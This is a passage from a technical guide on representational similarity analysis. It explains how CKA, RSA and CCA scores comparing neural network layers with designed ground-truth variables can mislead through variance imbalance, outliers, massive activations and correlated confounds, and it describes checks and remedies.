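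The raw input is a further baseline, because the variables may already be easy to read from the pixels. In Reizinger and colleagues' test on simple shapes, for example, the pixels predicted horizontal position almost as well as the trained network did. The network had kept the variable and made it slightly easier to read. Without the comparison, a reader might wrongly conclude that the network had discovered it.

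A comparison between a layer and the raw pixels must account for their different widths. A 64 × 64 greyscale image has 4,096 pixels, so with 1,000 inputs the chance score for mean squared CCA is 1 for the pixels and 0.51 for a 512-unit layer. The layer could look worse than the pixels for this reason alone. Computing the scores on held-out inputs, with a penalty on large weights for both tables, avoids the problem.

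**An upper reference** is the score that successful recovery would get with the same index and the same number of inputs. Chun and colleagues compare recordings from the same brain areas in two monkeys and use those scores as a benchmark for their models. For designed variables, the experimenter can build an artificial layer that contains all of Z, plus nuisance units that match the real layer's width and variances. Comparing the real layer's score with this layer's score helps avoid mistaking a low maximum for poor recovery. With 512 whitened units and two variables, for example, a CKA of 0.06 would be nearly perfect.

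## Checking whether a few high-variance directions decide the score

Network B contains both ground-truth variables and network C contains only one, yet their CKA scores are 0.714 and 0.707. These are exact values for the whole environment, so using more inputs or a better estimate of chance would not separate the two networks. Network D also contains both variables, at their original scale, but scores only 0.155. Both errors occur because CKA and RSA weight each direction of the activations by its variance, and a layer can encode a variable perfectly along a direction that varies very little.

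### The arithmetic of both errors

Each unit in B, C and D is a multiple of one variable, and the three variables are independent. For such layers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between two vectors of variances, one for the layer and one for the ground truth. The cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths.

| | Variance due to z1 | z2 | u | CKA | RSA, averaged over backgrounds | RSA, all eight images |
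|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.714 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.155 | 1 | −0.12 |

B's score is (100 + 1)/(√10,001 × √2). C's score differs only in lacking the 1 in the numerator, and the CKA between B and C is 0.9999. D's score is (1 + 1)/(√83 × √2). The background adds nothing to D's numerator but contributes 81 of the 83 under the square root in the denominator.

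RSA has the same problem with B. Once the backgrounds are averaged, B's squared distances are 400 for conditions that differ in position, 4 for those that differ in size and 404 for those that differ in both. These are all within 4 of C's, so B's correlation with the ground truth is hardly higher than C's.

D's RSA score over all eight images is negative, even though the network contains the ground truth. Two images are 4 or 8 apart in D if they share a background and 36 to 44 apart if they don't, so the background almost completely determines the distances. Two different images that share a background must differ in position or size, so their ground-truth distance averages 5.33. Images with different backgrounds can match in both, which lowers their average to 4. The pairs that are further apart in D are therefore closer on average in the ground truth, which makes the correlation negative.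 Including each image's zero distance from itself would raise the correlation to 0.155, the same as D's CKA.

Averaging over the background turns D into A, so both scores rise to 1. This works because the experimenter knows the background and can show every shape on both backgrounds. Averaging doesn't help with B, where the imbalance is between the two variables of interest.

Nuisance variance can also be spread over many units. The appendix to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong, irrelevant noise to one of two identical representations lowers their CKA to √(k/P) or less, where k is the number of dimensions in the original representation and P is the number of inputs. With two dimensions and 100 inputs, this upper bound is 0.14, about as high as the chance score can be for unrelated representations.

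*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) adjusted synthetic data to make it more similar to brain recordings. Some of the resulting datasets had high CKA or regression scores without encoding the variables of the animals' task. Decoding those variables from the real recordings required at least several principal components. As the optimisation raised CKA, the synthetic data captured a second component with lower variance only after the score was already high, though it captured both components when their variances were about equal.

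### Networks that learn two variables but mostly vary with one

Ordinary training often produces something like B's imbalance. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on 32 binary inputs. Half the inputs carried an easy feature, which a single layer can extract, and half carried a hard one, which requires an exclusive-or (XOR) computation. Measured by RSA, a network trained to report both features closely resembled one trained to use the easy feature.

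In the same study, the similarity of two networks trained on the same task also depended on the task. Pairs of image classifiers trained to recognise shapes had an average RSA score of 0.62, while pairs trained to recognise textures, a harder task, had 0.41. Pairs of untrained networks had 0.62. A moderate score may therefore reflect how consistently networks encode a variable more than whether they encode it.

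Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) examined the imbalance in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. Their basic network had four hidden layers and received 32 binary inputs (64 according to the paper's appendix). It had an easy output, the value of a single input, and a hard output, the parity of four other inputs (whether an odd number of them were 1). The remaining inputs were noise. Training continued until both outputs were perfectly accurate on new inputs.

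They then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained, by predicting the activations from the feature. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper about what the results mean for neuroscience, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%. For both features, the final step of the task was a linear readout from this layer. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, particularly while the network was learning the hard one.

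Variance shares like these are enough to make CKA misleading. Suppose the easy feature accounts for 50% of the variance along one direction and the hard feature for 5% along another. If the other 45% is spread thinly over many directions, the layer's CKA with the two features is 0.77, compared with 0.71 for a layer that lacks the hard feature. If the other 45% lies along a single direction, CKA is 0.58, which is lower than the score for the layer that lacks the hard feature.

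Training order explains part of the gap. Teaching the network the hard feature first narrowed the gap, though the easy feature still dominated. Teaching the easy feature first made little difference, since networks learn it first anyway.

**The number of possible codes** explains another part of the gap in variance between the easy and hard features. All the simple ways to represent a single input are linearly equivalent, but a network can compute a nonlinear feature through different intermediate steps. For example, it can compute the XOR of X and Y as "X or Y, but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X". These routes produce different activations. Lampinen and colleagues therefore labeled each of the 16 possible patterns of the four relevant inputs separately, and measured how much variance all the labels explained together. Any function of the four inputs is a weighted sum of these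 labels. The gap remained large when the network had learned both features at once. It vanished when the network had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance. A ground truth that lists only the parity would miss the activity for the intermediate steps.

How much variance a feature explains also depends on how common it is in the training data. When one easy and one hard feature were each present in only 10% of the training examples, each explained less variance than an equally difficult feature present in 50%, although the network was perfectly accurate on all four. In transformers, features that came earlier in the network's output generally explained more variance.

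The direction of the imbalance is hard to predict. Networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) ended up slightly favouring the hard feature. Convolutional image networks without shortcut connections between layers favoured colour, the easiest feature, while ResNets, which have such connections, favoured shape even though they had learned colour first. An experimenter therefore has to measure each variable's share rather than assume that the simplest one in Z will dominate.

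To check whether the network used the weak direction, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the activations predicted with a feature present and with it absent, then added or subtracted multiples of this difference. Moving the activations along the easy feature's direction reversed the network's answer about that feature for every test input, without changing its answers about the hard one. Moving them along the hard feature's direction likewise reversed only the answers about the hard feature, unless the change was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change because its "present" and "absent" activations were closer together. An index that overlooks the 5% therefore misses something the network uses.

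The same study compared networks trained on different pairs of features, with five random starts per pair. RSA did not rank these networks by what they computed, since two networks that both computed parities could score as less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. Results were qualitatively similar with cosine instead of Euclidean distances, and with rank instead of Pearson correlation.

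It is debatable whether "bias" is the right word for these effects. One objection is that the features do differ in how they are computed, and their variances have real effects. For example, when Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on top of the finished layer, with both features equally good predictors of the label, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature as the predictions became more reliable. The 2025 paper treats this objection sympathetically but argues that common analyses still lead researchers to biased conclusions about the system. For ground-truth comparisons, weighting by variance is a bias if the claim is that the layer contains the variables, but the variance is part of what the experimenter wants to know if the claim is about geometry or about what a later learner will pick up first.

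### Equivalent networks with different scores

In Lampinen's experiments, networks whose variances differed had usually also differed in what they computed or how they were trained. But a network's variances can also change without any change in its function. This matters for the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them should resemble one another. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of this principle for networks without redundant units. If two such networks solve a hard enough task and their final layers match up to a linear map, then, apart from rare exceptions, their earlier layers match unit by unit, except for the order and scale of the units.

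The theorem does not guarantee a high CKA between ordinary networks, because they can have redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi give an example with two uncorrelated features of equal variance. One network has M copies of the first feature and one of the second, and the other has one copy of the first and M of the second. Each network splits a feature's original outgoing weight among its copies, so both compute the same function, and an invertible linear map turns one layer into the other. Their CKA is 2M/(M² + 1), which is 0.8 for M = 2, 0.198 for M = 10, and approaches 0 as M grows.

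Copying a unit has the same effect on CKA as enlarging it. A layer with 100 copies of z1 and one of z2 has a CKA of 0.714 with the ground truth, the same as B. Many networks also allow units to be rescaled directly. The common ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by ten multiplies its output by ten. Dividing the next layer's weights on that output by ten then leaves the network's output unchanged.

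Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show how far such changes can go in networks with one hidden layer. A broad class of changes that preserve the function reduces to scaling features, duplicating them and adding features whose effects on the output cancel. For ReLU networks, the range of RSA scores that one function allows against a fixed reference grows with the width of the layer, until it reaches limits that do not depend on the function at all. (Their version of RSA correlates the two tables of dot products between inputs.)

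If no input is a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights allowed, the limits on the RSA score are −1 and 1 for any reference table whose entries vary. For P inputs, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 units beyond the minimum width are always enough to reach these limits. For 100 images of 64 × 64 pixels, that is 4,949 extra units. The reference could be a ground-truth table, so networks with the same input-output behaviour can have almost any RSA score against the ground truth.

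This proves that such networks exist, but not that training finds them. Theiss and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, all the versions of a network with the smallest possible sum of squared weights share one geometry. In that geometry, redundant features disappear and each remaining feature is weighted by its contribution to the output. Training with a penalty on large weights pushes a network toward this minimum, but the theorem requires reaching it exactly. Even then, z1 and z2 would be weighted by how much the output depends on each, which need not match their equal scaling in Z.

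The two papers differ over what contravariance can explain. Theiss and colleagues argue that it cannot by itself explain why networks converge, because larger models can have more freedom even when their tasks are harder. Yamins and Nayebi accept that scaling and copying distort CKA, and propose removing redundant units and giving each remaining unit the same total variance. This correction would raise B's CKA with the ground truth to 1. If later layers used D's background unit, that unit would count as much as z1, and D's CKA would rise to 0.82.

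The correction treats individual units as meaningful, so it doesn't help with B after a 45-degree rotation, when both units already have equal variance. Yamins and Nayebi find that individual units don't have this special status in a transformer's residual stream, the running sum that carries information between its layers. Studies of the residual stream therefore need a different correction.

### Finding out what decides the score

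The variance spectrum, the list of variances along the principal components from largest to smallest, shows whether a few directions could dominate. It does not show what those directions encode, since B and C have identical spectra. The experimenter should also compute the share of the activations' variance that each ground-truth variable explains. For z1 and z2, the shares are 99% and 1% in B, 99% and 0% in C, and 9% each in D. A dominant direction can also come from a few extreme inputs, so the experimenter should check for those separately.

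A further check is to remove one variable from the activations and recompute the score. To remove z2, the experimenter predicts every unit from z2 by regression and subtracts the predictions. This lowers A's CKA from 1 to 0.707, but B's only from 0.714 to 0.707. With 100 inputs, a change of 0.007 is half the typical deviation of debiased CKA under shuffling, so B's score gives almost no evidence about z2. D's score is misleadingly low, but it does depend on z2, since removing z2 halves it from 0.155 to 0.078.

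### Remedies and their costs

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, unchanged | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| R² for z1 and for z2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| CKA after averaging over the background | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| CKA after whitening the layer | 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| CKA after removing the first component | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |

Scoring each variable separately is the best way to test a claim of linear recovery. The per-variable R² gives the right answer for all three networks. A separate CKA for each variable is less useful because it still depends on variance. For z2, it barely differs between network B (0.01) and network C (0).

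RSA can also score each variable separately, by fitting the layer's squared distances as a weighted sum of three distance tables, one each for position, size and background. Over the eight images, the fitted weights are 100, 1 and 0 for B; 100, 0 and 1 for C; and 1, 1 and 9 for D. These equal the variances in the table at the start of this section. A small weight still has to be compared with the weights from shuffled data.

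When the regression used to compute R² magnifies a weak signal, it also magnifies any noise in that signal. Suppose both of B's units carry independent noise with a variance of 0.1. The R² for z2 is then 1/1.1, or 0.91. If the second unit were 0.1·z2 instead of z2, its signal would have a variance of only 0.01, and the R² would drop to 0.09. So once there is noise, R² also depends on scale, but it depends on a variable's strength relative to the noise, not relative to the other variables.

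**Whitening**, which gives every direction the same variance, turns B into A, even after a rotation, and separates B from C. But it scales up weak noise just as it does a weakly encoded variable. If B had a third unit that output only noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, its CKA before whitening would stay at 0.714. After whitening, the noise would count as much as z1, and the score would be 0.82 instead of 1. With hundreds of such units, the score would be close to 0.

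Lampinen and colleagues (2025) object similarly to ignoring variance altogether. Their network had only two outputs, so all but two dimensions of its last hidden layer had to be irrelevant to its behaviour. Whitening gives each irrelevant dimension as much weight as the other two. It also turns CKA into mean squared CCA multiplied by a constant, which removes CKA's protection against high chance scores in wide layers.

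Partial whitening amplifies low-variance noise less than full whitening does, because it adds a constant to each component's variance before dividing the component by the square root of that sum. In the example with the noisy third unit, a constant of 0.01 brings CKA back to nearly 1, because 0.01 is far larger than the noise variance of 0.0001 and far smaller than z2's variance of 1. The experimenter needs some estimate of the noise to choose the constant, for instance from repeated runs of a network with random elements. No constant works if the noise has a higher variance than the variable.

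**Removing the top components** shows what the remaining directions encode. Without its first component, B retains only z2, C retains only the background, and D is a perfect copy of the ground truth. Lampinen and colleagues saw the same contrast in a trained network. When they kept only the top two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature, but it stayed at chance on the hard one until they kept at least four. When they removed the top components instead, accuracy on the easy feature fell first. Ding and colleagues also deleted principal components from the language model BERT's representations to test the indices themselves.

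Removing a top component may remove one of the wanted variables. B's score after removal is 0.71 because z1 is now missing, and removing a component from A would lower its score from 1 to 0.71. Noise also makes up a larger share of what remains. Experimenters could tune the number of components they remove until the score looks good, so they should report the score for every number from zero upwards.

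Averaging out a known nuisance such as D's background, or subtracting its predicted effect, is safer than removing whichever component is largest. If the nuisance correlates with a ground-truth variable, subtraction also removes part of that variable. Neither method helps with a nuisance the experimenter did not record.

If the claim is that the layer has the same geometry as the ground truth, B's low score is correct and whitening would hide the mismatch. The experimenter should then report the unmodified CKA or RSA score with each variable's share of the variance, so readers can see which variables may have had little effect on the score.

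## Checking for outliers and shifted groups of inputs

Network D has a low CKA with the ground truth because its background unit varies strongly across all the inputs. A unit that responds to a single input can lower the score just as much. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, with the eight combinations of position, size and background equally frequent. If network A gains a third unit that outputs 100 for one input and 0 for the rest, its CKA with the ground truth falls from 1 to 0.14. The first two units still equal z1 and z2 on every input, so both R² values and the mean CCA stay at 1.

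The third unit is 0 on 999 inputs and 100 on one, so its variance is 9.99. The other two units each have a variance of 1, so that single input accounts for 83% of the layer's total variance.

| Third unit's output on the one input | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.998 | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| RSA, Pearson correlation of squared distances | 0.53 | 0.006 | 0.0001 |
| RSA, Spearman rank correlation | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
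| Mean CCA | 1 | 1 | 1 |

RSA with Pearson correlation falls faster than CKA. An output of 100 adds 10,000 to the squared distance between the extreme input and each of the other 999, and the correlation includes all of these distances. CKA first subtracts row and column averages, which removes most of the added 10,000. Rank correlation hardly changes because it ranks these distances as the largest but ignores their size.

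CCA stays high here because the extreme value is in a unit of its own. If the 100 were added to the first unit instead, on an input where both variables are +1, the R² for z1 would drop to 0.11 and the mean CCA to 0.66, even though 999 of the 1,000 rows would still match the ground truth exactly.

### The limit when a group of inputs moves

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far such a change can lower linear CKA. They start with a centered table X and make a copy in which a subset S stays in place while all the other inputs move a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between X and the copy approaches

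ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √PR(X)

Here ρ is the share of inputs that stay in place, so ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1 for an even split and close to 0 when S is small. The middle fraction is the squared distance between S's centre and the overall centre, divided by the average squared distance of an input from the overall centre. PR(X) is the participation ratio, as in the formula for chance CKA.

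The formula does not include the direction of the move. Which of the two groups moves does not matter either, because centering leaves only their relative position. Once the groups are far enough apart, the copy's geometry reflects almost only group membership, so the limit is the CKA between X and a single column that records which inputs moved.

For network A, X is the ground truth and the copy is A with an extra unit. If the unit shifts every image whose shape is on the right, the limit is 0.71, because group membership is then the same as z1. If it shifts every image with a bright background, the limit is 0, because the two groups have the same centre in the ground truth. Network D is partway to this second limit, since its third unit places bright and dark images 6 apart.

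For a single outlier among n inputs, S can be the outlier, with all the other inputs moving away from it, so ρ is 1/n and ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1/(n − 1). In the example with 1,000 inputs, the limit is 0.0014, exactly the chance score for a layer dominated by one direction. At that limit, ordinary CKA would give the same score to a layer that contains both variables perfectly as to an unrelated one.

The move may not affect a linear classifier. Suppose a classifier separates the two groups by comparing a weighted sum w·x with a threshold. If the move is along a direction v perpendicular to w, then w·(x + cv) = w·x, so every input stays on the same side of the boundary and at the same distance from it for any c, even though CKA approaches the limit above. Similarly, the move does not affect the next layer of a network if that layer's weights are perpendicular to v.

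### Shifts made on purpose

Davari and colleagues tested this on 20,000 artificial points, half from one 1,000-dimensional cube and half from another beside it. They moved the second cube away in a random direction, which left the distances within each cube unchanged. CKA between the original and moved data soon fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of 0.11 for these cubes. An RBF kernel prevented the fall only when its width was 0.2 times the median distance, a setting Kornblith and colleagues had already found less informative.

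They then recorded the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 images in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Shifting one class away from the others, in a direction that crossed no class boundary, brought CKA between the original and shifted activations close to 0, although one linear classifier could still label both sets with over 90% accuracy. Shifting a single image also lowered CKA, but the image had to be moved much farther.

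Networks can also learn such shifts. Davari and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network to keep its outputs while changing its CKA map, the table of CKA scores between all pairs of its layers. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%. Versions retrained to make all layers similar, make all layers dissimilar, or produce a map resembling a Christmas tree had accuracies of 85.5%, 85.4% and 85.5%, respectively. The first two were also within half a percentage point of the original on corrupted images. In one retrained network, the representations of some images from a single class had moved far from those of all other images, although the training objective did not specify this shift.

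Their other experiment, which does not depend on the theorem, tests for misleadingly high scores. They compared a network trained on the correct labels with one that had memorised random labels and an untrained one. The early layers of the three networks had high CKA with each other, but their filters looked very different, and linear classifiers trained on those layers showed that the features were not equally useful. Kornblith and colleagues had found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks, so the result may depend on the architecture. It is one more reason to score an untrained network as well when comparing representations with ground-truth variables.

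Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on CKA in general, and that many applications may never encounter some of these shifts. They are most concerned about models whose training the researcher did not control, such as downloaded ones. An experimenter who trained the network need not worry that someone manipulated its score, but ordinary training can also produce extreme inputs.

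### Dominant inputs in image networks

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) reported that the CKA maps of very wide or deep image classifiers contain a large bright square, a "block structure" in which many consecutive layers look almost identical. The layers in the block shared a first principal component that accounted for much of their variance. Removing that component nearly eliminated the block.

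Two years later, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced the component to a small group of images. Most images had small values along it, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant images had blue backgrounds for one network and white backgrounds for another that differed only in its random initialization. Plain blue images produced even larger activations in the first network than the photographs did, while plain white images had much less effect.

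Removing the 10% most dominant images eliminated the block in all three training runs examined, and in one run removing 1% was enough. Linear CKA showed the strongest blocks, but cosine and RBF kernels were also sensitive to the dominant images, and removing those images eliminated the blocks for every kernel tested. Scaling each row to the same length, as a cosine kernel does, is therefore not a sufficient remedy, because the dominant images still point in a different direction from the other images.

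These results come from comparisons between layers, but the same images would affect a comparison with designed variables. Two networks could encode the variables equally well and score differently because one responds strongly to blue backgrounds and the other to white ones. The dominant images also changed during training, sometimes long after the block had appeared, so a jump in the score during training may come from a few inputs rather than from the network learning the variables.

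Nguyen and colleagues do not regard the dominant images as noise, since background colour is a real property of the data. But the networks did not need to respond to it so strongly. Adding a training penalty on any first component that explained more than 20% of a layer's variance removed the block without lowering accuracy.

### Extreme activations in language models

In language models, a few units in each layer reach values far above the rest. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, describe these massive activations as pervasive. They typically occur on particular tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), especially the first one. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that once a token develops a massive activation, its activations stay nearly the same from layer to layer, even for very different texts.

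Centering subtracts each unit's average, so a unit that outputs 7,000 for every row of the table has no effect on CKA. A unit that outputs 7,000 only at the start of each text creates a shifted group of inputs. If two layers share this group, their CKA can be close to 1 whatever else they contain. For example, we can compare the version of A that has the extreme input with a layer that contains only the background u and the same third unit. Their CKA is 0.985, although they have nothing in common except their response to one input.

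Scores this high also occur in practice. In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a small language model to imitate the internal activations of a larger one. Before any training, middle layers of the two models had a CKA of up to 0.99, although the small model scored 24.5% on a mathematics test and the large one 82.9%. They found that a few massive units dominated the similarity. The largest unit's average magnitude was 47 times the median in the small model and 57 times in the large one. When they recomputed CKA between layers without the top 1% of units in each model, different layers matched best, and the final layers had a CKA of only 0.38.

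The effect of extreme units on similarity depends on the model. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) used cosine similarity to compare how language models represent negation in different languages. In two Gemma models, massive units substantially inflated the average similarity, which was about 0.96. In another model, removing the most extreme unit raised the average from 0.54 to 0.64. In Qwen and Llama models, removal changed the average by at most 0.002.

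Massive activations at the first token will tend to lower CKA in a ground-truth comparison, because the designed variables usually have no extreme value there. The simplest precaution is to leave out the first token or to take every row of X from the same kind of position, such as the last token of each sequence.

The model may still need the units that are removed from the analysis. When Yang and colleagues excluded them from the training objective, the small model's final score on the mathematics test fell from 11.3% to 5.6%. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that the same kind of outlier appeared again in models with a separate, protected channel for their answers, and presents this as evidence that the outliers serve a function.

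### Rank-based and neighbour-based indices

Indices that use only the order of distances limit how much any one input can change the score. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, propose the triplet similarity index (TSI), the share of triplets of inputs for which both tables agree on whether the first input is closer to the second or to the third. An extreme input can change only the triplets it belongs to. However extreme the values, the TSI of an otherwise perfect layer cannot fall below 0.997 if one input in 1,000 is extreme, or below 0.94 if 2% are.

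Soares and colleagues moved 2% of the points in an artificial dataset and in the activations of an image network. As they moved the points further, CKA with the original data fell almost to 0, while TSI stayed near its guaranteed minimum. The overlap between nearest neighbours also fell almost to 0, which is surprising for a local measure. This happened because standard code uses dot products to find the neighbours. A huge vector has a huge dot product with a large share of the other inputs, so it replaces their true neighbours. With Euclidean distances, the overlap stayed near 1.

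Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, change the kernel instead. Each input counts as similar only to its nearest neighbours, and its similarities add up to a fixed total, so a lone outlier has little influence. In a test like the one with two cubes, their index settled at a fairly high value as the clusters moved apart, whereas CKA kept falling. Their index also showed no block structure in an image network. In a benchmark of similarity measures, it ranked best for vision, but ordinary CKA did better for language, so it is not a general replacement for CKA.

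Local indices can miss large changes. Soares and colleagues give an example in which a whole cluster moves but the neighbour overlap stays at 1. If a designed variable separates the inputs into distant clusters, an index that compares inputs only within clusters will not test how the layer arranges that variable.

Designed variables also produce ties unless they are continuous, and ties complicate both kinds of index. With z1 and z2 as the ground truth, each input shares its row with a quarter of all inputs, so its ten nearest neighbours are not well defined. Ties also change the scale of TSI. Soares and colleagues give a chance score of 0.5 for data without ties, but 37.5% of triplets are tied in this ground truth. For a layer without ties, their formula gives a chance score of 0.31, and the highest possible TSI is 0.625.

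### Checking the inputs

The check starts with each input's share of the total squared activation. To compute it, the experimenter centers the columns, sums the squared entries in each row, and divides by the sum for the whole table. In network A every input has a share of 0.1%, but with the third unit included, one input has a share of 83%.

These shares can miss a shifted group, because if half the inputs move away from the other half, all the inputs may be equally far from the centre. Plotting the inputs along the first principal component, as Nguyen and colleagues did, reveals such a group. A binary variable in the environment can also produce two clusters, as z1 does in B's inputs, so the experimenter should colour the plot by each designed and nuisance variable to see what separates them.

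The experimenter should then recompute the score without the inputs that have the largest activations, for example the top 0.1%, 1% and 10%, removing the same rows from X and Z and centering both again. The rows should not be chosen by their effect on the score, because almost any score could be improved that way. The report should include all the results, including the score computed on every input.

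Bootstrapping over inputs shows how much the score depends on which inputs are in the sample. The experimenter repeatedly draws 1,000 inputs with replacement from the 1,000 available and recomputes the score each time. In the outlier example, about 37% of the resamples leave out the extreme input and have a CKA of 1, while the others have a CKA of about 0.14 or less. An average or a standard error would hide this split, so the experimenter should plot the scores.

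Resampling with replacement also creates identical rows. Debiased CKA leaves out each input's similarity to itself but not its similarity to its copies, so the copies bring back some of the chance agreement that debiasing is meant to remove. Drawing half of the inputs without replacement avoids this. With video, the experimenter should draw whole episodes.

The choice of what to resample also matters. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a comparison of language models, reports bootstrap intervals for CKA averaged over 91 pairs of models. These intervals describe the variation between models, but they would not reveal an input that is extreme in all of them.

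Finally, the experimenter can compare CKA with a rank-based index. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* did this by repeating its key analyses with Spearman correlation instead of Pearson. If CKA is low and the rank-based score is high, a few extreme inputs are a likely cause. If both are low, the difference probably involves many inputs. For example, D's TSI is only 0.66 because its background unit changes the order of distances throughout the data. TSI also separates B (0.88) from C (0.56), which CKA hardly distinguishes.

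### When the rare input is the event

Removing an extreme input is a mistake if a ground-truth variable records it. Suppose an alarm sounds only in the unusual input, and the ground truth consists of z1, z2 and the alarm, each scaled to variance 1. CKA then ranks the networks in the wrong order, because the network with the third unit contains all three variables but scores 0.69, while network A, which does not respond to the alarm, scores 0.82. Removing the unusual input makes the alarm column constant, and both networks score 1, so CKA cannot distinguish them.

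An R² for the alarm alone does distinguish them. It is 1 for the network with the third unit and close to 0 for A. But one alarm is not enough evidence that a network responds to alarms in general, because the unit might respond to something else about that input. An experimenter who built the environment can generate several hundred more inputs with an alarm, vary everything else about them, and compute the R² on inputs held out from the fit.

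## Checking the inputs and the possibility of a different code

So far, every combination of position, size and background has been equally frequent in the example. Suppose instead that 90% of the images show either a large shape on the right or a small one on the left, so z1 and z2 have a correlation of 0.8. A layer whose only unit is z1 then has a CKA of 0.91 with the ground truth instead of 0.71. It also predicts size with an R² of 0.64, although it doesn't respond to size. More images of the same kind would not change these scores, and there are no outliers to remove.

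CKA can also understate what a network encodes, even when the images are perfectly balanced. Network E contains both variables, but its CKA is only 0.5 because it encodes size in a form that CKA does not detect.

### Variables that vary together

For a layer that contains only z1, CKA is √((1 + r²)/2), where r is the correlation between the two variables. The mean squared CCA is 0.5 for any r, because CCA orthonormalises the variables. RSA also stays at 0.5 if the experimenter averages the rows for each combination of values, since rare and common combinations then count equally.

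All of these indices can mislead when a ground-truth variable correlates with a surface property outside Z. Suppose position and size are independent again, but the background is bright in 90% of the images with large shapes and dark in 90% of those with small ones. Network C, which tracks position and background, now has canonical correlations of 1 and 0.8, which raises its mean squared CCA from 0.5 to 0.82. If the background matched the size in every image, C's activations would be identical to B's, and no index or probe could show that C ignores the shape's size.

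### High RSA scores from a single pixel

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, built an extreme case of such a link. They trained one image classifier on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and others on the same images with one added pixel whose location indicated the class. The classifiers trained with the pixel classified images perfectly when it was present but performed near chance when it was absent. The original classifier did equally well on both kinds of image.

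An iterative search chose the ten pixel locations so that the distances between them had a rank correlation of over 0.90 with the distances between classes in the original classifier's activations. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two kinds of classifier was then about as high as between two normally trained ones. The score was much lower when the pixel distances were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the class distances, and all the scores were low on images without the pixel.

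Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. They used 3,200 images from a macaque study and replaced the single pixel with a 5 × 5 patch. The networks that relied on the patch matched the recordings about as well as normally trained networks did (t(23) = 0.89, p = 0.38). These statistics come from *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, the supplement to an earlier version of the paper.

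The last experiment addressed the objection that a surface property would rarely have the right distances by accident. The pixel placement followed only the hierarchy of the categories. For example, pixels for animate things were close together, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. Networks trained with this placement matched human brain recordings about as well as normal networks did (t(28) = 0.46, p = 0.65), and better than networks trained with random placements. A non-significant difference doesn't prove that two scores are equal, and the monkeys and people had seen the images without the added pixels. But many surface properties, such as colour and texture, could follow the same hierarchy.

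Dujmović and colleagues do not know whether such confounds explain published results. They consider RSA more useful when a researcher builds one of the tables from an explicit hypothesis, as in a comparison with designed variables. Even then, the experimenter knows what Z contains but not which property of the images led the network to arrange them in the same way.

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore raised a similar objection in the 1990s, before RSA existed. One person may represent a dog as small in size and medium in speed, and another as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog has the same position in both arrangements, but the positions mean different things.

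### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

Similar inputs tend to produce similar activations in a network's early layers, whatever the network has learned. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, propose removing this influence from CKA and RSA:

1. Compute a similarity table K⁰ from the raw inputs, using the same measure as for the layers.
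2. Replace each layer's table K with K − αK⁰. The coefficient α comes from a regression of K on K⁰: it is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the sum of the squared entries of K⁰.
3. Compute the index from the new tables. For CKA, first discard any negative eigenvalues, because subtraction can produce a table that no set of activations could have.

One demonstration used two random networks, each made by adding strong noise to every weight of a trained network. Their first layers had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The correction lowered the score to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained and fine-tuned pair. The demonstration used only 20 images, so chance agreement may have contributed to the uncorrected scores.

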